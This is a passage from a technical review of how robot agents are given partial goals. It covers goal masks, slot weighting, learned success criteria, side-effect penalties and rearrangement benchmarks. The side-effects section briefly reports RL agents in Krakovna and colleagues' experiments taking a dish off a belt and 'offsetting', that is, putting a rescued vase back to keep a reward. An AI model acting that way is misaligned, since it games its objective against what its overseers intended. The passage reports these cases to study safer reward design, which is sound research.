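Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, return to the idea of moving one object at a time, but without SMORL's narrow reward. Their agent learns a policy and a value function entirely from recordings, with a reward that depends only on whether it has reached the goal. The value function estimates how many steps it takes to get from one scene to another. When the goal is far away, these estimates become too rough to guide single actions, so a second network proposes intermediate scenes.

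That network is a diffusion model, which produces a sample by gradually removing noise. Given the present scene and the final goal, it generates several scenes that the robot might reach within a set number of steps. The agent discards any that the value function rates as too far away, picks the remaining one closest to the final goal, and pursues it for a fixed time before generating new ones.

With three cubes on the table, the proposed scenes moved 1.36 cubes on average in a general rearranging task and 1.04 in a stacking task. No rule limited the number of cubes the network could move. In the recordings, a scripted robot handled one cube at a time, and the diffusion model can generate one of the possible next moves. A similar network trained to predict a single best answer moved 2.96 and 2.82 cubes in the same tasks. If the red cube moves next in some recordings and the green one in others,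 such a network tends to blend the two and move both cubes part of the way.

Each of these intermediate goals is a complete scene in which the mug has moved and the vase is still in its place, so the vase is a protected entity for that step. When SMORL works on the mug, by contrast, its goal leaves out the vase.

The next table compares the full system with the same policy pursuing the final goal directly. The figures are success rates, except for the Tetris-like blocks, where they are the average overlap between the blocks and their goal positions.

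| Task | Input | With intermediate goals | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving three cubes by lifting or pushing | True state | 82.5% | 51.5% |
| Stacking cubes | True state | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Moving three cubes by lifting or pushing | Images | 64.3% | 25.0% |
| Setting a drawer, window, button and cube | Images | 61.5% | 53.0% |
| Pushing and turning Tetris-like blocks | Images | 61.4% | 31.6% |

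The gain on the drawer and window task is within the variation between training runs. On stacking, a method that simply imitates the recordings did just as well, at 43.8%. Both methods had recordings in which the scripted robot deliberately built and repaired stacks.

Small changes probably account for only part of the improvement. With the network that moved nearly every cube, success at moving cubes from images was 55.5%, more than double the rate without intermediate goals, but success at stacking fell to 9.0%. That network also often proposed impossible scenes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of cubes moved.

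The system also did worse with more objects: its success rate from images fell from 64.3% with three cubes to 9.5% with six. Each step involves only one or two cubes, and the intermediate goals make the final goal easier to reach, but that final goal is still the entire goal image.

### What choosing objects cannot express

Some requests can't be expressed by choosing which objects to include in the goal. Suppose a person wants a cup 10 cm in front of a plate, wherever the plate is. The goal photo shows the plate at the 50 cm mark on the table and the cup at 40, but the plate now stands at 70. If the goal includes only the cup, the robot puts it at 40, which is 30 cm in front of the plate. If the goal includes both, the robot also moves the plate 20 cm, which the person didn't ask for. The robot should put the cup at 60. A partial goal can't specify this because it gives each chosen object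 its own target, while the request fixes only the cup's position relative to the plate.

*Visual Foresight* handles such requests with a classifier, a network that predicts whether an image shows success. The person supplies a few photos of finished scenes, such as a fork to the right of a plate in several different places. The classifier has already been trained on successes and failures from many other tasks, where it could learn that relative positions often matter and the arm's pose doesn't. A few more training steps on the new photos adapt it to the task, and the planner then searches for actions whose predicted outcome it classifies as a success. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more effort than clicking on a pixel. The classifier's score is also less informative far from the goal, because every outcome below a certain confidence gets a zero.

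SMORL's goals also don't cover parts of objects. A person may want to turn a mug so that its handle faces the wall, but the goal has only one position for the entire mug. Designated pixels work better for this. Finn and Levine had their robot rotate objects by marking both ends and setting goals for them to move in opposite directions. This often worked, although in one test the robot pushed an empty bottle too close to its centre of mass, so the bottle slid instead of turning.

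A goal image may also fail to show where the chosen object should go. Haramati and colleagues had to change two of their drawer tasks because the goal image showed a closed drawer with the cube hidden inside. Even with the cube selected as the only object that counts, the agent couldn't have worked out from the image where to put it.

Finally, a goal might specify one attribute of an object and not another. SMORL's reward and the Chamfer reward both compare only positions, so neither rewards an agent for getting the orientation right. In another test from Haramati and colleagues, the agent had to turn two T-shaped blocks to a given angle, and their position didn't matter. In both cases, the designers chose which attribute counts before training. The operator of *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* can choose it for each request, but only because that system's reference state lists position and rotation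 as separate numbers.

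## Can the agent work out which differences were requested?

So far, someone has had to choose which objects the goal applies to, either a person who clicked on the mug or a designer who decided before training that only cubes would count. It would be easier if the agent could compare the present scene with the goal image and work out which differences the person wants.

The agent can't work out which differences were requested from the two images alone. A difference between them may be incidental, and so may a similarity. In the running example, the mug, the bowl and the arm differ between the two images and the vase doesn't. Each of the four may or may not matter, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible partial goals, and the scene in the photo satisfies them all. One person might want the mug moved and not care about the bowl. Another might want the bowl moved 5 cm to line up with a place mat, and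 have shifted the mug only to get it out of the way. Both could give the robot the same photo. A rule that uses only the two images would infer the same goal for both people, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

Such a rule can still be right most of the time if it includes good assumptions, for instance that people rarely care where the arm ends up, but those assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the two images.

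*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. In its example, a robot carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. From one demonstration, the robot could conclude that it should stay close to the person, avoid the laptop, do both, or just move in curves. The simulated experiments use five features, such as the distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug, and each can count in favour of a path, against it or not at all. That makes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case in which no feature matters.

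### Assuming that the biggest change matters most

Slot-JEPA, the planner that compares where each slot appears in the present scene and in the goal image, relies on a simple assumption: the more a slot's mask has to change, the more it matters. Wen and colleagues compute the weight of slot k in three steps:

1. Find the slot's change dₖ, which is the average absolute difference between its present mask and its goal mask over all patches.
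2. Average these changes over all the slots to get d̄.
3. Set the weight wₖ to dₖ ÷ d̄, but raise it to 0.05 if it is lower and cut it to 5 if it is higher.

The planner takes a weighted average of the slots' transport costs to keep background slots that never change from dominating the overall cost.

We can roughly estimate the rule's effect by applying it to the running example, using displacements in centimetres instead of mask changes and leaving out the background. The average displacement is 18.75 cm.

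| | Displacement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 40 | 2.13 |
| Arm | 30 | 1.60 |
| Bowl | 5 | 0.27 |
| Vase | 0 | 0.05 |

The bowl's influence shrinks, as it should, but the arm still has 75% of the mug's weight. The planner would choose plan A only if that share were below about 11%. With these weights, plan A scores about 1,447 and plan B about 213, where lower is better, so the planner chooses plan B and still leaves the mug 10 cm short. The vase, which the person wanted to protect, has almost no weight.

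Real mask changes would probably favour the arm even more. Once an object's old and new outlines no longer overlap, moving it further doesn't change more patches, so its size matters more than how far it moves. Suppose the mug covers 6 patches and moves clear of its old outline, which changes 12 patches. The arm covers 60 patches in each image, and 30 of these are the same in both, so 60 change. If the bowl changes 10 patches and the vase none, the mug's weight is about 0.6 and the arm's is 2.9. The transport cost also grows with the size of the mask, so the arm's size increases both its weight and its transport cost.

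Slot-JEPA still did well on simulated robot tasks. The table gives the number of successes for V-JEPA 2.1 (the patch-based planner Slot-JEPA builds on), the same planner with Slot-JEPA's predictor, and the full Slot-JEPA system.

| Task | V-JEPA 2.1 | With the new predictor | Slot-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching (18 cases) | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Picking up (30) | 19 | 22 | 27 |
| Rotating (30) | 6 | 13 | 25 |
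| Placing (30) | 0 | 12 | 23 |
| All (108) | 38 | 63 | 93 |

The new predictor accounts for 25 of the 55 extra successes, and the weights are one of several changes behind the other 30. Wen and colleagues tested several parts of the system separately by removing the transport cost, replacing the predictor, and changing which past events the predictor receives. They never ran the system with equal weights, so these results don't show whether the weighting helps.

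The tests also suit the assumption. Each goal image comes from a scripted run that completed the task from the same starting scene, so almost everything that changed did so because the task required it. Some scenes contained an extra block as a distraction, which looks the same in both images and gets a low weight if the script left it alone. The tests don't include a goal photo in which someone has moved an object, such as a bowl, by accident. Even the heavy weight on the arm helps in the longer tasks, which have two goal images in sequence, because an early image of the gripper at the object shows the robot where to grasp.

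### Learning from several goal images

Additional goal images help because incidental differences tend to vary from one image to the next. If the mug is in the same place in every image while the bowl and the arm move around, the mug's position is probably part of the request.

An early agent that used this idea appears in *DisCo RL* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2021). Its goal is a probability distribution over states instead of a single state. In the simplest version, the distribution is a Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions, and the reward is

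r = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s lists all the positions in the current state, and μ lists their averages over the example goals. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each position varies and which positions vary together. Without the −½, the expression is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) also uses for Gaussian goals.

When the positions vary independently, the formula is simply half the masked distance with a minus sign, and each part's weight is 1 divided by its variance. For example, take four photos of finished scenes, with positions measured in centimetres along the table:

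| | Positions in the four photos | Average | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 79, 81, 79, 81 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowl | 20, 20, 40, 40 | 30 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Arm | 10, 70, 70, 10 | 40 | 900 | 0.001 |

Suppose plan A puts the mug at 80 but leaves the bowl 5 cm and the arm 30 cm from their averages. Its penalty is ½ × (0 + 25/100 + 900/900), or about 0.6. Plan B matches the averages for the bowl and the arm but leaves the mug 10 cm short, for a penalty of ½ × 100/1 = 50. The agent picks plan A, even though no one told it to ignore the arm.

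When they estimate Σ⁻¹ from examples, Nasiriany and colleagues also set any entry below 0.25 to zero. In this example, that would remove the bowl and the arm completely. But if the positions were in metres, all three weights would be well above 0.25, so the effect of this step depends on the units.

The covariance matrix can also represent a request that can't be made just by choosing objects, such as placing a cup 10 cm in front of a plate, wherever the plate is. If the photos show plates at 30, 50 and 70 cm and cups close to 20, 40 and 60 cm, both positions vary a lot but the gap between them hardly varies. The reward then depends mostly on the gap, so when the plate is at 70 cm, the agent gets a high reward for putting the cup at 60 cm.

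In one experiment, a simulated arm had to put a red block in a box and ignore three other blocks, whose true positions it received along with the red block's. With 30 to 50 examples of success, DisCo RL did about as well as an agent trained with the true reward. It also beat an earlier method that trains a classifier to recognise success, though that method was designed for hundreds or thousands of examples. In a separate test with images, the agent used a Gaussian over the image's encoding and learned to move its hand to a fixed place despite visual distractions.

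A person who wants something slightly different each time would have to provide a new set of photos for every request. Nasiriany and colleagues partly avoid this by learning from pairs of states. Each pair contains a complete final arrangement and an intermediate state in which one particular object, say the red block, has already reached its final place. Across 30 to 50 pairs, the red block's position in the intermediate state always matches its position in the final arrangement, while the other blocks can be elsewhere. Given a new final arrangement, the agent can then compute a goal that tightly constrains the red block's position and only loosely constrains the rest. This is close to what someone with a single goal photo needs, but the pairs already specify which object each step concerns.

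Examples can mislead the agent when they happen to share a feature that nobody requested. Suppose someone takes all four photos in one afternoon, with the robot parked in its resting pose. A person places a mug to within about a centimetre, but a motor might park the arm to within a millimetre. The arm's variance is then 0.01, which gives it 100 times the mug's weight. Plan A's penalty rises to about 45,000, compared with 50 for plan B, so the agent does even worse than it would with equal weights.

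More photos solve this only if the incidental details vary independently from photo to photo. A bowl that is equally likely to be on the left or the right has a 1 in 8 chance of being on the same side in all four photos, and almost no chance in 30. But 30 photos from the same afternoon all have the same light. The person can vary the light, the bowl and the arm between photos, but that requires knowing what doesn't matter, which is also most of what choosing a mask requires.

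### Learning from the success criterion

A benchmark's success criterion lists exactly what counts, so a designer can use it when training the model. In the experiments by Hara and Suzuki, the following have to match the goal:

| Task | What has to match | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Positions of pusher and block combined; angle of block | 20 units; 20° |
| Moving a cube | Position of cube | 4 cm |
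| Posing a two-joint arm | Each joint angle | 0.05 radians |
| Stacking cubes | Position of object; position of hand | 4 cm; 2 cm |
| Inserting a coffee pod | Position of pod; position of hand | 4 cm; 2 cm |

These lists don't always reflect what a person would ask for. Someone who wants a pod in the coffee machine doesn't care where the robot's hand ends up. Hara and Suzuki wrote the last two criteria themselves. Their coffee test needs the hand's position to distinguish one goal from another, because the pod ends up in the machine in every recording. A test of the pod's position alone would accept about a quarter of the states from unrelated recordings. In the T-block task, the criterion adds the squared errors of the pusher and the block. The pusher typically accounts for 86% of the total, so a test nominally about pushing a block mostly measures whether the pusher stops in the right place.

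Hara and Suzuki add a training term that penalises the errors a linear readout makes when recovering the listed positions from the encoding. They apply the readout both to encoded images and to the world model's predictions, and discard it after training.

The next table shows how success rates changed, in percentage points, when the readout had to recover the hand, the object or both. In the T-block task, the pusher counts as the hand. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

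| Task and starting success rate | Hand only | Object only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking, 30.1% | −1.3 | −0.4 | +5.05* |
| Coffee pod, 34.0% | 0.0 | +3.9* | −0.6 |
| Moving a cube, 68.5% | +0.25 | +3.4* | +3.25* |
| T-shaped block, 91.5% | +2.0* | +0.2 | +3.5* |
| Stacking with a ready-made encoder, 32.0% | +7.1* | −7.7* | +4.2* |

The best version of the main model gained 3.4 to 5.05 points on each of the four tasks. These gains are modest, and they are somewhat uncertain because each comes from a single trained model. Five versions of the stacking model with both readouts, which differed in random seed and settings, gained from about 1 to 11 points.

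The 7.7-point loss came from stacking trials in which the object was already close enough to its goal position, so the robot only had to move its hand. These made up nearly half of the stacking trials, and training on the object alone cut success in them by almost 20 points, from 61.2%. In trials where the object also had to move, success rose by 3.2 points from 5.7%, which was not a significant change. The main model showed a similar trade-off on stacking. Training on the object alone raised success by 6.8 points when the object had to move and lowered it by 7.9 when only the hand did. Training on the hand alone had the opposite effect.

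This trade-off didn't appear on every task whose criterion includes the hand. On the coffee task, training on the object alone raised success by 5.25 points even in trials where only the hand had to move. On the T-block task, it caused no significant loss in either kind of trial. Training on the object alone might also help on the stacking task for someone who only wants the object moved, although the trials with a moving object also required the hand to finish in the right place.

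Training the main model on the object alone made the hand's position easier to recover, yet the hand ended up further from its goal. A poorer record of the hand's position therefore doesn't explain the model's losses on stacking. They may occur because the object takes up a larger share of the goal distance, but Hara and Suzuki leave the question open. With another ready-made encoder, V-JEPA 2, training on the hand also made its position easier to recover but cut success at stacking by 5.1 points. An encoding can make the relevant facts available without making the goal distance depend on them in the right proportions.

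### Taking the choice from an instruction

The easiest way for a person to supply the missing information is to say what they want. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) explains why one group of tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, depends entirely on instructions. The group's ten tasks share the same scene and objects, and all ten goals are possible from that starting point, so a robot can't tell from the image what to do. In another group, each scene has only one task, so a robot could in principle learn which task goes with which scene and ignore the instruction.

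Hwang and colleagues use a language model to turn an instruction directly into a mask. Their robot's state is a list of 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of its gripper, a table, a laptop and a person. Given "Stay away from the laptop" and a description of these numbers, the language model marks each one as relevant or irrelevant. Ideally, it marks only the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant.

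The obvious next step would be to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but a mistake by the language model would then delete something the robot needs. Hwang and colleagues instead train the reward function to ignore those numbers. For each irrelevant number j, they add random noise to it and penalise any change in the reward:

penalty = (1 − mⱼ) × |r(state with number j changed) − r(original state)|

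This is only one term in the training objective, so the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mask. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn rewards from instructions, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data.

Instructions can be ambiguous too. If the person says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path curves around the laptop, the person probably meant the laptop. If it avoids several things, the language model lists all the possible meanings, and the system trains on each.

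Other systems turn the instruction into a set of objects. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to list the objects an instruction involves, such as the item to pick up and its container. The system then removes everything else from the image before passing it to the policy, which limits the policy's input as well as its goal. *MOSAIC* (2026) instead trains a policy to predict three masks from the image and the instruction, one each for the target object, the destination and the surrounding obstacles. The obstacle mask lets the policy represent things it should avoid, but the bowl and the vase would presumably both count as obstacles.

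Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the instruction for the target position as well, in a system called *Metric-VLA*. Given "move the bottle 10 cm to the right", it works as follows:

1. A network finds the bottle in the image. Other models outline it and estimate its position and orientation in three dimensions.
2. The system takes the number from the instruction and predicts the direction. The goal position is the bottle's starting position plus 10 cm in that direction.
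3. After each short block of actions, a tracker updates the bottle's position and orientation, and the policy receives what remains between them and the goal.

If the instruction doesn't specify an orientation, the system sets the rotation part of that remainder to zero. In the running example, "move the mug 40 cm to the right" would produce a goal only for the mug's position, so the handle could point anywhere. As in InterPrior, a zero could also mean that the mug already has the required orientation, but here the policy can use the instruction to tell the two cases apart.

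On a real robot, the system carried out 88 of 121 commands, compared with 29 for π₀.₅, the policy it builds on. The test checked the object's final position and orientation, not the arm's pose. The system differs from π₀.₅ in several ways, so the result doesn't show how much the masking contributed.

Planners with world models can also replace the goal image with text. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained to match videos with descriptions. For each candidate plan, the planner predicts the encoding of the resulting video, then picks the plan whose predicted encoding best matches the instruction. Without a goal photo, there is no accidental bowl position to reproduce. Choosing among 12 recorded motions in simulation, the planner succeeded in 87% of 288 new tasks, while ten policies trained on the same recordings averaged 22%.

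This choice depends heavily on the matching model. When the planner used the true outcomes instead of predictions, it succeeded in 93% of tasks, but in only 33% with a smaller version of the same matching model. Text is also less exact about where things should go. When the planner had to work out its own pushes, in 51% of trials it moved the named cube at least 3 cm without disturbing unrelated objects. The task had no exact destination, so it was easier than putting a mug where a photo shows it.

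*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) tries to recover that precision by turning the instruction into a target state in the world model's encoding. The planner can then use a distance to that target, much as it would with a goal image. But the target still encodes a whole scene, so it probably includes an arm pose that nobody asked for.

None of these language-based systems combines an instruction with a goal photo, though the two would complement each other. "Move the mug" identifies the requested difference, and the photo shows where the mug should go. But the instruction doesn't mention the bowl or the vase, so the agent would still have to guess that it may move one but not the other.

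## What happens to the things the goal leaves out?

With a mask that keeps only the mug, the agent doesn't have to copy the bowl and the arm in the photo, but the goal no longer protects the vase, as plan C showed. Plan D gives a clearer comparison because it differs from plan A only in shoving the vase 50 cm.

Plan D has a whole-scene distance of 925 + 50² = 3,425 and, like plan A, a mug-only distance of 0.

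The whole-scene distance correctly ranks plan A above plan D, but wrongly ranks plan B, which leaves the mug 10 cm short, above both. The mug-only distance correctly ranks plan B last but wrongly ties A and D. Both mistakes involve the squared difference for an object, which pulls that object toward its place in the photo. This pull moves a bowl that someone nudged and keeps an untouched vase in place, and deleting the term removes both effects.

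### Protecting objects where they stand

The most direct repair is to add protected entities to the goal and compare each with its starting state, as Ebert and colleagues did with designated pixels. The mug's target still comes from the photo, while the vase's target is wherever it stood when the robot began:

d = (mug's final place − mug's place in the photo)² + (vase's final place − vase's starting place)²

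The robot needs no second photo for this, because its first camera image already shows where the vase was.

| What the goal includes | Plan A | Plan B | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, from the photo | 925 | 100 | 3,425 |
| Mug from the photo | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Mug from the photo, vase from the start | 0 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Mug from the photo, vase and bowl from the start | 0 | 125 | 2,500 |

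Plan A now has a lower cost than any other plan. The last row shows that protecting the bowl as well adds nothing to plan A's cost, because plan A never touches it. Someone who isn't sure what matters could therefore protect everything except the arm, much as Zhang and colleagues' household agent treats every unknown feature as locked.

The photo would be a worse source for the vase's target. Suppose whoever staged the photo bumped the vase by 8 cm. With the photo as the target, plan A would have a cost of 64, and the planner would choose a plan that moves the one object the person wanted left alone.

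This repair doesn't fully protect the vase, because the vase's term is only one part of a sum. Pushing the vase 3 cm adds no more to the total than leaving the mug 3 cm short, so a planner will trade one for the other. If the vase cracks without moving, the total doesn't change. The starting state is also a poor target for anything that moves by itself. If a person picks up the vase halfway through the task, the distance rises and the robot has an incentive to put it back. Somebody also has to list the protected objects, and people tend to forget the ones that are already as they should be.

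### Penalising lost options

Researchers in AI safety have tried to avoid the list with a general penalty on side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, and d measures how much worse s is. The number β sets how much the penalty counts.

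The agent's behavior depends heavily on the baseline, the state against which the penalty measures change. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would be irreversible. An alternative baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. In another test, the agent received a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from this baseline. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Their solution, the stepwise baseline, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and it avoided both problems.

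For d they propose relative reachability. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, and each extra step multiplies it by a discount γ, such as 0.99. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

d(s; s′) = average over y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

For example, a vase might be in one of three states: on the left of the table, on the right, or broken. It starts on the left. Moving it to the right takes 10 steps, and breaking it takes one. If the agent moves it to the right, the reachability of "left" falls from 1 to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and no other state's reachability falls, so the penalty is about 0.03. If the agent breaks it, "left" falls from 1 to 0 and "right" from 0.90 to 0, so the penalty is about 0.63.

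The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore about 20 times the penalty for moving it. With γ set to 1, moving it would incur no penalty. That is sensible for an agent that mustn't do permanent harm, but it does little to help a person who cares where the vase stands. Plan D would incur almost no penalty as long as the vase stayed upright.

In Krakovna and colleagues' clearest test, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it sideways. An agent with no penalty took the shortest route. So did an agent whose penalty depended only on whether it could restore the baseline state exactly, because neither push was fully reversible and both got the maximum penalty. An agent with a relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

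The main objection is that the exact method doesn't scale, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. It requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other state. If the mug, bowl, arm and vase could each be in 100 places, there would be 100 million states and 10¹⁶ pairs of states.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a handful of extra reward functions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the idea that a broken vase interferes with every objective that involves vases, so an agent that keeps its options open for many objectives will probably keep them open for the right one too. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect under extra reward function i if it took action a now and then acted as well as possible. With n such functions, and ∅ for doing nothing,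 the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − (λ/n) × [ |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)| ]

The extra reward functions can be random. In small grid worlds, five of them were enough to prevent most of the side effects that Turner and colleagues tested for.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported a larger test in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which living cells spread and die by simple rules. The agent had to create or remove certain cells, and its side effects were the green patterns it disturbed. Turner and colleagues used a single extra reward, the output of an autoencoder that compresses the agent's view to one number. In the hardest task, where new cells appeared at random, their agent earned 111% as much reward as an agent with no penalty and caused 39% as many side effects. In the other three tasks, it caused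 about 28%, 63% and 75% as many.

They also tested a plain penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state, which is close to protecting every object where it stands. In the three tasks where nothing else moved, this penalty limited side effects at least as well as their method, but the agent earned less reward. In the task with random new cells, the agent usually earned no reward and wandered about. Starting states may therefore be good enough targets on a tabletop where nothing else moves, but much worse ones in a kitchen with people in it.

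The objection to this method is that its penalty does not depend on what the person values. It counts any change in what the agent could achieve, including changes the person wants. When Turner and colleagues raised λ too far, the agent stopped moving. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concluded that penalties of this kind faced important unsolved problems. Researchers still build on the idea, for instance in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

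### Reading preferences from the scene

A third approach is to infer which changes the person would mind. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that a robot usually arrives in a place where people have been acting for some time. If a fragile vase is still intact in a busy room, people have probably been taking care not to break it.

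Their algorithm considers possible preferences θ and asks how likely each one makes the scene that the robot found, s₀. It adds up the probabilities of all the past sequences of actions that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = sum of p(sequence | θ) over all sequences that end in s₀

It picks the θ that makes s₀ most likely, then adds the resulting reward to the one for the task.

Suppose a person crosses the room by one of ten equally short routes, and four of them go through the vase. Someone who doesn't care about the vase leaves it intact with probability 0.6, and someone who does care always leaves it intact. After one crossing, an intact vase is weak evidence that the person cares, with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 0.6. After five crossings, the ratio is about 13 to 1. If no route passes near the vase, its survival is not evidence either way.

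Shah and colleagues' algorithm failed in the last case, a simulated room where the vase was far from the person's path but on the robot's, and the robot walked into it. In the other rooms, the algorithm always produced the intended behaviour, while each alternative failed in at least one of them. One of these rooms had a toy train running round a track. An agent that tried to keep everything as it found it broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in one place. Shah and colleagues' agent inferred that the train's condition mattered but its position didn't, and an agent with the relative reachability penalty also left the train intact. In another room, the train needed a new battery to keep running. Relative reachability counted using up a battery as a side effect, while Shah and colleagues' agent inferred that the person would want it used.

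For a partial goal, this is the most attractive of the three ideas because it could separate the vase from the bowl without anyone listing them. But it assumes that the robot knows exactly how the world works and has a hand-written list of relevant features, such as the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned networks. Given a single state of a simulated robot, its agent could reproduce the skill that had led to that state, but working out which objects on a table to protect is a different problem.

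None of these methods appears to have a published test with slots or goal masks. Turner and colleagues' autoencoder is a learned representation, but it reduces the whole view to one number, so it doesn't represent a vase separately. The closest slot-based work is *Do-JEPA* (2026), a world model that learns to confine the predicted effects of an action to the right objects, but it adds no penalty. A planner with such a model could predict the scene twice, once under the candidate plan and once with the robot standing still, and penalize every slot outside the goal that differs between the two predictions. This would resemble the protected-entity cost, but with a baseline that allows for things that move by themselves.

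### When something has to move

Suppose the bowl stands in front of the mug, and the robot has to push it 20 cm aside to get a grip. A rule that the bowl must never move makes the task impossible. If the penalty depends on how far the bowl ends up from where it started, the robot gets a penalty of 400 unless it puts the bowl back. If the bowl's position doesn't matter, the robot can leave it anywhere.

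Some necessary changes can't be reversed. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They therefore prefer a penalty to a strict rule, so that the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the reward for a slightly shorter walk can't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. This works only if the penalty's weight, β, suits both cases.

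Whether the robot should undo a reversible change depends on what people expect. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) sets a strict standard. Its robots must find something out by experimenting with apparatus on a bench, and a run succeeds only if the robot also restores the bench, so the agent must "keep track of what it changed and undo the rest".

A general penalty does not easily separate this kind of tidying from offsetting, because in both cases the agent reverses its own change. It puts the bowl back after getting the mug, or it puts the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. A baseline in which the agent never acted encourages both. The stepwise baseline encourages neither and may discourage tidying, because once the bowl is 20 cm to the side, moving it back counts as a new change. Making the bowl a protected entity with its starting place as the target avoids this problem, because the person has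 already decided that the bowl belongs there.

Even when nobody minds where the bowl ends up today, its position can affect later tasks. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot moving coloured blocks learns of its tasks one at a time. While moving block A to the red region, a planner that considered only the current task put block F in the blue region. The next task was to move block B there, so the robot had to move F again. A planner that also estimated the effort of likely future tasks put F in an unused white region from the start, which took slightly more effort. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses this idea to define side effects. It gives the agent an extra reward for staying able to do other tasks later, including when the current task requires an irreversible change.

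### Scores that drop when something else moves

A benchmark can reveal collateral changes only if it measures them. The room rearrangement task has measured them since Weihs, Deitke and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Visual Room Rearrangement*. An agent first walks through a simulated room and records what it sees. The experimenters then remove the agent, move or open one to five objects, and bring the agent back to restore the room. The goal covers every object but not the agent's position, so it resembles a whole-scene goal with the robot masked out.

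An object counts as correctly placed if its bounding box overlaps the target box enough, meaning that their shared volume is at least half of their combined volume. A broken object never counts. Let M_start be the set of misplaced objects when the agent returns, and M_end the set at the end. The strict score, %FixedStrict, is then

- 0 if M_end contains any object that was not in M_start
- 1 − (size of M_end) ÷ (size of M_start) otherwise.

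If the agent disturbs one object, it loses the credit for everything else. But the score compares only the start and the end, so the agent may move an object out of the way as long as it puts it back.

Other rearrangement benchmarks are more lenient. *SplatR* (2024) also reports the plain share of objects fixed, and the ratio of objects misplaced at the end to objects misplaced at the start, which can exceed 100%. *Embodied Scene Rearrangement Planning* (2026) has an object success rate that counts only the objects that needed to move. In *Housekeep* (2022), where an agent tidies a house without a goal image, the denominator is the number of objects that were misplaced or that the agent touched.

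Suppose five objects are misplaced and two agents each fix four of them. The second agent also misplaces a vase that was in the right place.

| Score | Careful agent | Agent that moves the vase |
|---|---|---|
| All objects correct | 0 | 0 |
| Share fixed, or object success rate | 80% | 80% |
| *Housekeep* object success | 80% | 67% |
| Misplaced at end ÷ at start (lower is better) | 20% | 40% |
| %FixedStrict | 80% | 0% |

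Early agents did badly on the strict score. *A Simple Approach for Visual Rearrangement* (2022) raised the best result from 1.9% to 15.11%, and its agent fully restored 46 of 1,000 rooms.

### Do manipulation benchmarks notice?

Like Hara and Suzuki's cube-moving test, many manipulation benchmarks check only the target. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines BEHAVIOR-1K, a large set of simulated household tasks. The benchmark's score depends only on the final states of target objects, so a robot that drops the chopping board on the floor while slicing vegetables loses no points.

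One proposed score adds a subgoal for each supporting object, such as a board. The subgoal fails if the object falls or ends up more than 10 cm from where it started. On 20 tasks, violations of these subgoals lowered the scores of the two best policies from 0.395 to 0.356 and from 0.338 to 0.304. These drops probably understate the problem, because the robots often failed before they could disturb much. A robot also gets credit for doing nothing. In a lunchbox task with six ordinary subgoals and two supporting objects, a robot that never moved would score at least 2 out of 8.

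*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) puts obstacles in the robot's path. A trial counts as a collision if any object other than the target moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if the robot presses on furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. The paper tests three policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. The table gives the results in cluttered scenes.

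| Policy | Success | Success without a collision | Trials that disturbed another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 61% | 48% | 27% |
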